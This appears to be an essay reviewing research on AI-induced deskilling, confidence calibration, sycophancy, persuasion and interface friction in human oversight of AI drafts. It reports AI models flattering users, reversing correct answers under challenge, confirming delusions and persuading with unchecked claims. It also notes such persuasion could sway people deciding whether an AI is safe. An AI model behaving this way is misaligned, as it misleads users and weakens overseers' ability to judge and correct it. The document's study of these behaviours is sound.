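Suppose an AI summary records a patient as taking no blood thinners, although the medication list includes one. A skilled clinician notices the conflict (verification), works out how the drug changes the possible causes of the patient's symptoms (reconstruction), and delays a procedure until someone has checked the dose (boundary awareness).

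The template doesn't say how many planted errors a clinician has to catch. An organisation could derive a figure from the error rate it is willing to accept:

required catch rate = 1 − (acceptable error rate ÷ AI's error rate).

If the welfare department's AI gets 5% of drafts wrong and the department will accept 1% wrong decisions, officers have to catch at least 80% of the errors, ignoring any good drafts they spoil. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, they have to catch only 50%. This threshold falls as the AI improves, which is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' view that better AI does not remove the need for understanding. Their best reply is that the remaining errors may be the strangest and most harmful. In that case, the department should base the threshold on how much harm the errors do rather than how many there are.

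### Lost skills and weaker learning

A person who uses AI can lose a skill they already had, or learn less of a new one because the AI did the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts studies by which of these effects they examine and by whether researchers randomly assigned access to AI.

The clearest sign that experienced people lose ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for precancerous growths called adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for detecting adenomas. They looked only at procedures done without it. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors performed all 1,443 of these. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI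 was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients' ages don't seem to explain the fall in the detection rate. Doctors find adenomas much more often in patients over 60, so a younger group of patients could have lowered the rate. But the odds of finding one fell by 31% after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, compared with about 27% in the raw figures. Because the study compares the same centres before and after, something else that changed there, such as workload, could still explain the result.

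The result may also reflect a change of habit rather than a lost skill. A doctor used to the AI's prompts may search less carefully without them, and might recover as soon as a colleague reminded her. Romańczyk speculated that overreliance explained part of the fall (Rogelberg, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, so they can't say whether the detection rate later recovered. Other colonoscopy research suggests the opposite effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes results from Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal".

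The randomised experiments are about learning. In one at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of the developers, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

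The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of the 27 available points. The AI group was also not significantly faster on average, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging, which is the skill an overseer needs when AI-written code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

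Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who only asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. But participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which require fewer questions, though they did not test this. Their pilots also show how hard it is to keep AI out of a test. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

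Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The weaker learning may also last. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*, by alexbaxter1, describes a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which students who studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later.

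The MIT study of real and fake news, described earlier from a press account, is weaker evidence of lost skill than its headline figure suggests. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports on three sessions. In each one, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, then judged new items alone. The fall of 15.3 percentage points is in their judgments of the new items, between the first session and the third. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from before the study started, but participants had already used the chatbot when they judged the new items in the first session.

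Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger fall, with some recovery between sessions. Nearly all of the larger fall was on fake items. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the chatbot caused either fall, but a month of discussions with it did not make participants noticeably better at judging news by themselves.

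| Study | Random access to AI | Skill at the start | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | Already held | During the three months after AI arrived |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | New | Right after the task |
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | Still forming | Soon after practice |
| Barcaui | Yes | Still forming | 45 days later |
| Rani and colleagues | No | Partly held | Before and after each use of AI |

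To show lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to give AI to a random half of a group of already skilled people for some months, then test everyone without it, both immediately and some weeks later. None of these five studies did that.

### Sudden collapse or gradual decline

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses once understanding falls below the threshold, instead of getting steadily worse. While the AI works, it makes up for what people have forgotten. When an unusual case requires them to work out which assumption failed, they can't. Lin and colleagues argue for this claim but offer no data.

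A slow decline in skill can also look sudden if the department doesn't measure it. Suppose officers can at first resolve 90% of irregular files without AI, and this share falls by two percentage points a month. After two years they can resolve 42%. If the AI first fails badly in month 24, the department will see two years of good results followed by a disaster, although the officers' skill had been falling steadily.

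Oversight can also get worse faster than the skills behind it. Suppose the officer must get ten steps right to find a fault. If she gets each step right 99% of the time, she finds the fault in 90% of cases (0.99¹⁰). That rate falls steeply but smoothly as her accuracy per step declines, to 60% of cases at 95% accuracy and 35% at 90%.

A deadline can make oversight fail abruptly as an officer gets slower. If rebuilding a calculation used to take her 15 minutes and now takes 25, she will still manage when she has half an hour, but fail nearly every time when she has 20 minutes. The department could then restore her oversight by giving her ten more minutes, even if her understanding stayed the same.

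To test the claim, researchers would need to measure the same people many times as their use of AI grew. They would have to score each person's understanding separately from their success at handling faults, and plot one against the other. A sharp bend at a similar level of understanding for most people would support the threshold, while a straight line or gentle curve would count against it. Researchers would also have to look at each person's results, because if 20 officers each suddenly lost the ability to handle faults, but in different months, their average would fall gradually.

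The colonoscopy study compares two periods and the news study has three sessions, so neither has enough measurements to show whether the decline is gradual or sharp. The difference matters for staffing. If the decline is gradual, a slightly lower test score means slightly worse oversight, and managers can weigh that against the time the AI saves. If oversight drops sharply below a certain score, managers need to keep officers well above that score, and they don't yet know what it is.

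### Measuring gain, dependence and drift

Eduardo Di Santi and Carla Florida propose four measures in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. They call it amplification when people and AI do better together than either does alone and people keep their own ability. Delegation means that people hand over the reasoning and gradually get worse without the AI. If H is a person's score alone, A is the AI's score alone and T is their score together, the measures are:

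- collaborative gain = (T − the higher of H and A) ÷ the higher of H and A
- dependency ratio = A ÷ T
- human reliance index = 1 − dependency ratio
- cognitive drift rate = (later H − earlier H) ÷ time between the two tests

Despite its name, the human reliance index is meant to indicate how much the person contributes, not how much they rely on the AI. In Di Santi and Florida's example, an engineer diagnoses 70% of faults correctly alone, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%. The gain over the AI alone is (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80, or 0.15, the dependency ratio is 0.87, and the human reliance index is 0.13. If the engineer's own score fell over the following year, the good joint result would hide what they call an automation trap.

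The first three measures contain the same information whenever the AI is better than the person, because the gain then equals (1 ÷ dependency ratio) − 1. The dependency ratio also doesn't measure who did the work. If an officer and the AI each get 80% of claims right, her ratio is 1 whether she copies every AI draft or never looks at one.

Di Santi and Florida tested the measures only in a computer simulation, and they say studies of real people have to come next. They gave 1,000 simulated workers six skills each, which grew with practice and could fade with repeated use of AI. In three versions of the simulation, workers used AI always, half the time or as little as possible. In the settings for which the paper gives full results, the dependency ratio was 1.00 for workers who always used AI and 1.48 for those who used it least. The second figure is high because these workers did much worse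 than the AI, not because they depended on it.

The researchers built skill erosion into the simulation, so it can't show that AI erodes skill. They set simulated workers to learn about 48 times faster alone than with AI. No version produced a positive gain until they added a term that let a worker's remaining skill improve the joint result. This shows that protecting people's skills isn't enough if the workflow never uses them, but not how often real workflows use them.

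The cognitive drift rate is the most useful of the four because it requires a department to test people without AI. In the simulation, however, it was close to zero in all three versions, even though the workers who always used AI had very little skill left. The simulation calculated the rate at the end of each run, when these workers had probably lost most of what they could lose. Because the rate measures only change, an officer who has already forgotten everything would also show no drift. The department should record the score itself as well as the change, since the Cognitive Integrity Threshold concerns how much an officer still understands.

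Small tests will also produce false alarms. An officer who gets 79 of 100 files right in January and 73 in July has a drift of minus one point a month, but chance could easily explain a difference of six files. Combining the results of ten officers would give a much clearer answer. Scores are comparable only if the tests are alike. In a pilot analysis for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

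### Skills that people can safely give up

Meta.mk notes in its report on the MIT study that calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic and satellite navigation has weakened their ability to find their way. Few people would give up either tool. Perhaps nobody needs to keep the skill of assessing a benefits claim by hand, either.

This is right for parts of the job. The officer doesn't have to add up twelve payslips in her head or remember each rule's number. According to Lin and colleagues, clinicians don't need to be able to diagnose patients without AI either, as long as they can still set out the possibilities, detect contradictions and recognise when to escalate.

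Calculator users also keep some understanding. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and sees 3,990 can tell it is wrong, because the answer must be near 400. Even if she has forgotten long multiplication, she can still estimate well enough to catch a typing error. She also has less to check than the officer does, because a calculator is right whenever she enters the calculation correctly, and nobody asks her to vouch for its arithmetic. The department asks the officer to sign drafts from a system that can misread a good file.

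If the department let the AI decide simple claims and had a separate team audit a sample, the officer could safely give up more of her understanding, because only the auditors would need to know how to assess such claims.

It is less clear that people can keep the smaller set of skills without practising the larger one. One of Lin and colleagues' tests asks clinicians to list the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of making a diagnosis, the skill they supposedly no longer need. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned to find faults by encountering and fixing them. If this is true of other work, an officer who spent ten years assessing claims may recognise a bad calculation long after she stops doing her own, while a recruit who starts with the drafting system may never learn to. Bainbridge made the same point about the successors of the first supervisors.

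Regular practice without AI, which experts cited by The Decoder recommend for doctors, might keep these skills alive. If an officer who handles 100 files a week assessed five herself, at an extra 16 minutes each, she would spend 80 more minutes a week. How much practice is enough remains unknown. Recruits probably need more than experienced officers, so the department should have them assess claims by hand before it gives them the drafting system.

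## How the AI's own behaviour affects its users' judgment

An officer who can still assess a claim herself needs some sign of when to do so, and often the only sign is in the AI's output. She will open the payslips if a draft refusal notes that "these two payslips may be copies", but she probably won't if the draft sounds as confident as the other 99. Her judgment therefore depends partly on choices the model's developers made in training, before the department designed a screen or wrote a procedure.

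### Confidence that matches accuracy

A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations, and researchers can use these to estimate how much confidence the model places in an answer. Calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the model's actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, then calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |average confidence − accuracy|).

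Suppose the drafting system gives 95% confidence to 60 drafts, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 90% confidence to another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25, or 13 percentage points.

A system can have no calibration error and still not help its user decide what to check. If the drafting system is right on 90% of claims and marks every draft "90% sure", the officer can't tell which drafts are more likely to be wrong. Trust that matches the AI's average accuracy is not enough for the same reason. The officer also needs discrimination, meaning confidence that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A system that is always 90% sure scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If the drafting system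 gave its real accuracy for each kind of claim, 98% for simple ones and 58% for difficult ones, it would score about 0.86.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well users can judge a model's confidence from what it writes. Participants read an AI's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study scored discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The internal confidence of the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, participants mostly thought the AI was more accurate than it was. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

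Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates to match. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Those who did change the AI's answer were right 33% of the time, on questions where the AI had been right 39% of the time. An accurate "I am not sure" helps an officer more than it helped these participants, because she can open the file or refer it.

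Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on realistic factual questions and finds that discrimination scores cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The review combines different models and methods, some from 2024, so it doesn't show how well the newest models perform.

### Reversing an answer under challenge

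A user who doubts an answer will often just type "Are you sure?" Two rates describe how a model responds: the share of wrong answers it reverses, which should be high, and the share of right answers it reverses, which should be low.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user challenges every answer, and the model reverses 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones.

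| | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps its answer | 56 | 6 |
| Model reverses its answer | 24 | 14 |

The model corrects 14 wrong answers but changes 24 correct ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Only 37% of its reversals (14 of 38) correct an error, so when the model reverses itself, its first answer is still more likely to be right, although the user probably takes the reversal as an admission of error. When the model keeps its answer, that answer is right 90% of the time (56 of 62).

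With these two rates, the model ends up with the right answer 70% of the time whether its first answer was right or wrong, so its final accuracy would be 70% regardless of its initial accuracy. A model that started at 95% would lose 25 percentage points. Users who challenge every answer therefore don't benefit from a more accurate model unless developers also reduce how often it switches away from right answers.

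Challenges work better when the user has a reason for them. If the officer challenges only 20 answers, each because something in the file looks odd, and ten of those answers are wrong, the same model corrects seven and makes three right ones wrong. A tester should compare "Are you sure?", which contains no new information, with a challenge that points to the duplicate payslip. The model should rarely change its answer after "Are you sure?", but it should usually do so after the specific challenge if the payslips really are copies.

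SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the user's rebuttal in about 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 44% and from right to wrong in 15%. These are shares of all cases, so they depend on how often the models' first answers were wrong and are not the rates at which the models reversed wrong and right answers.

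### How training on approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. It can come from training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. A rater who can't check the facts may prefer the answer that agrees with her. If raters choose a pleasing wrong answer over an unwelcome right one even 55% of the time, the preference model will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

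On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

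In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic advice affects people. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites a similar figure of around 45%, and 46% for behaviour that human judges considered inappropriate.

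Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so user ratings can't reveal the harm to their judgment. The experiments measured intentions after a brief exchange, so they don't show whether anyone later failed to apologise.

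### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, they mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes.

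One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following rates of severe potential.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
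| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions across her life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

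The most common way the AI could distort beliefs was by validating what the user already thought, and it rarely invented claims outright. In one group of conversations, it answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users mostly asked for what they got, such as verdicts on their partners or complete scripts for difficult messages, and they seldom pushed back. For this reason, Anthropic says that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", and that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

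Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, often expressing regret about a message they had sent. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything was wrong.

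The study also tested whether a preference model would reward such behaviour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This is better than the GPT-4o case would suggest, but it means ordinary training may leave the behaviour unchanged unless developers penalise it directly.

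The exact rates should be read with caution, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise estimates. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. Because these events are rare, even a few mistakes can also distort the rates. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two thirds of the severe ratings in that category would be false alarms. The study probably missed some cases too, because the first screening lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who regret something may never go back to tell the chatbot.

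They also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to rate. The people leaving ratings may have changed over that period, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### Persuasion

Unlike sycophancy, which leaves people with the opinions they already had, persuasion changes their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points further towards the persuader's side than a chat on a neutral topic did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters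 did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached with the AI's help. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation between averages, and the limit changed length and speed together,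 so the study doesn't prove that the claims themselves caused the effect.

False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference. Their feeling that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated (r = 0.05) to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

An AI that persuades someone of a correct answer can still make their judgment worse. Suppose the drafting system is right about a claim and gives the officer 37 reasons to grant it. Checking them at two minutes each would take her over an hour, so she checks none and agrees. She would have agreed just as readily if the reasons had been false. If this becomes a habit, she will accept more right advice and more wrong advice, which is a change in her bias and not in her sensitivity (her ability to tell right advice from wrong). She may also miss the one reason among the 37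 that decides the case, and then she can't explain the decision to the claimant's lawyer or notice when that reason doesn't hold in a similar claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that receiving a large amount of information could leave people better informed. That depends on the information's accuracy. Some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. Prior knowledge gave people a little protection, as the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

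When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for political opinions, which people have time to reconsider, but not for decisions that take effect the same day. It is also of little reassurance when an AI can argue with the people who decide whether it is safe to use.

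### Sending the user to other evidence or another person

Sometimes a model's most useful answer is that it can't settle the question. The usual way of scoring models discourages this answer, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
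|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Of the questions it answered, o4-mini got 24% right, compared with 46% for the newer model.

A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong will also withhold right ones when it declines to answer. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. In 100 questions, the user would get at most 37 right answers instead of 75. Few developers would accept that in a general chatbot, and most leading models seldom decline. A department might accept it for difficult claims, because the officer can take over the claims the system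 declines.

Instead of simply answering or declining, a model can give an answer along with the evidence that would confirm it. If a draft includes the note "The refusal depends on these two payslips being separate payments, which the employer can confirm", the officer knows what to check and whom to ask. She also has a reason not to feel sure merely because she and the AI agree, since both have relied on the same payslips. Adding "Please consult a professional" to every draft doesn't help her, because it doesn't distinguish the drafts that need a specialist from those that don't.

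### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says the model should serve people's deeper interests, not merely please them, and warns against making it obsequious. It is equally critical of excessive caution, which it calls help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Anthropic worries that a rule like always recommending professional help on emotional topics could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the user. The constitution's section on honesty says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

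The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have similar rules on honesty. The model should not change its position merely to agree with the user, and it may not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. For factual questions, the Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging a right answer therefore counts against the model, which a simple instruction to be cautious would miss. An October 2025 revision also added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. The Model Spec is less explicit than the constitution about whether users keep thinking for themselves.

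Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied contain many examples of this. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution gives little detail about its role in training. He also thinks it avoids hard questions, such as what happens when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with the aim of building trust in what AI tells people.

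HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests some of these aims by scoring models on six behaviours, including whether they correct misinformation, encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user. The researchers found low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values. Other AI models generated the test questions and graded the replies, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the replies improve anyone's judgment.

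These aims can conflict with what users want, which is often just the answer. Someone who asks for the date of a public holiday doesn't need a lesson in how to look it up. Constant hedging also miscalibrates users' trust. If a model is right 95% of the time and opens every answer with "I am not sure", its users will either reject good answers or learn to ignore the phrase, even on the one answer in twenty that is wrong.

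The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The officer may feel the same about adding up payslips, but she signs the letter, so on reflection she would want to know that two of them look the same, even if she would rather not be told that day.

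## Interface designs that make people check

A note that two payslips may be copies protects the claimant only if the officer reads and understands it before signing. The screen can make that more likely through what it shows, when it shows it, and what the officer must do before approving a draft. Friction is a deliberate step that slows the officer down or makes her think first. Some of the seven designs below add friction, and others only add information.

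| Design | What the officer sees | What she must do | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The draft with its reasons | Read them | Accepting a draft that rests on bad reasoning |
| Displayed uncertainty | The draft, marked "62% sure" | Decide how far to check | Trusting weak drafts as much as strong ones |
| Answer first | The file, then the draft | Record her own decision | Starting from the AI's answer |
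| Delayed advice | The file, then the draft after a wait or on request | Wait or ask | Accepting the draft before she has thought |
| Evidence without a verdict | Facts for granting and for refusing | Weigh them and decide | Settling on the first plausible answer |
| Questions or critiques | Questions about the draft, or comments on her own reasoning | Answer or revise | Missing a hidden assumption |
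| Risk-triggered check | An extra step on risky files only | Complete it | Missing errors where they are most likely |

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation should help the officer see where a draft went wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this by having people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answer law school admission questions. The study used AIs about as accurate as people working alone, so that the person and the AI could each correct some of the other's mistakes. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people.

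On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when a person had prepared them. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have persuaded people to accept the AI's answer without helping them judge whether it was right.

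Users' opinions of the AI did not show whether it improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it highlighted a phrase that a person had picked out to support its answer and, in doubtful cases, another to support the opposite answer. Only 57% found it useful when it showed just its confidence. Users who saw the highlighted phrases did not make significantly better decisions than those who saw only the confidence.

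According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. An explanation such as "The income is above the limit" saves the officer no work, because she still has to open the file. One that puts the two payslips side by side lets her see in seconds that they have the same date.

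There is less evidence on displaying the AI's uncertainty. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to everyone who got its advice, so we can't tell from their results whether the display helped. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) includes a design that highlights the words to which a language model gave a low probability. This would help the officer only if it highlighted the wrong income, and a model that has misread a file may give the wrong figure a high probability. As described in the last section, accurate wording about uncertainty improved people's estimates of whether the AI was right but not their own answers.

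### Thinking before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that force people to think. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

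The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to reflect cut overreliance by a quarter, but it undid less than half of the harm that wrong advice had caused. The three designs that forced reflection did not differ significantly. Among people who saw explanations immediately, also showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

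Total accuracy hardly changed. On the full task, including the replacement, it was 35% with explanations and 33% with forced reflection, a difference that could easily be chance. The figures for picking out the ingredient show how a design can reduce overreliance without improving the total. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people did 19 percentage points better on those, which should have added almost 5 points overall. Accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions:

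change in accuracy = (19 × 0.25) − (5 × 0.75) = 1 point.

This is a rough estimate, because the averages are statistically adjusted. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same reactions would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points (a gain of 1.9 and a loss of 4.5). A department might still accept that loss for draft refusals, because following a wrong one leaves a family without money.

### What friction costs

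The argument for friction is that a smooth interface makes it easiest to accept the AI's answer. La Rosa and Beretta argue in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that well-placed friction encourages reflection and keeps people in control. They also warn that steps such as a forced wait can backfire when time is critical, and that badly designed friction can cause frustration and habituation. In the alien-medicine experiment described earlier, answering first also made people slower under time pressure.

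Friction also annoys people. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs with immediate explanations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to pick one where users catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The benefits may be unequal too. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. On questions where the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thinking. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. The gap was much smaller for picking out the ingredient, where the first group improved by 21 points and the second by 17. People who enjoy demanding thinking also liked the forcing designs less than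 immediate explanations, while the others showed no clear preference. Some of the officers whom the step helps most might therefore be the first to turn it off if they could.

### Waiting or taking part

A forced wait gives the officer time to think, but she may spend it answering email. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested whether it helps to tie access to a person's own work instead of the clock. The study, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and included 398 people. Each wrote a short essay on the four-day working week from four source summaries, in one of four conditions:

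- One group had no AI.
- Another had a chatbot that would write text from the start.
- A third had a chatbot that at first only guided them. It offered to write text once their draft contained a position and a supporting claim.
- The last group had the same two-stage chatbot, but it unlocked at the moment it had unlocked for someone in the third group, whatever they had written themselves.

Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages based on the same sources, without AI help. The people who had unlocked the chatbot through their own work spent longer on the essay and less time on the passages than those with the ordinary chatbot, but total time did not differ significantly. They also checked the passages faster than the people whose chatbot unlocked by the clock. They were about as good as that group at spotting which passages had errors, and better at naming the kind of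 error.

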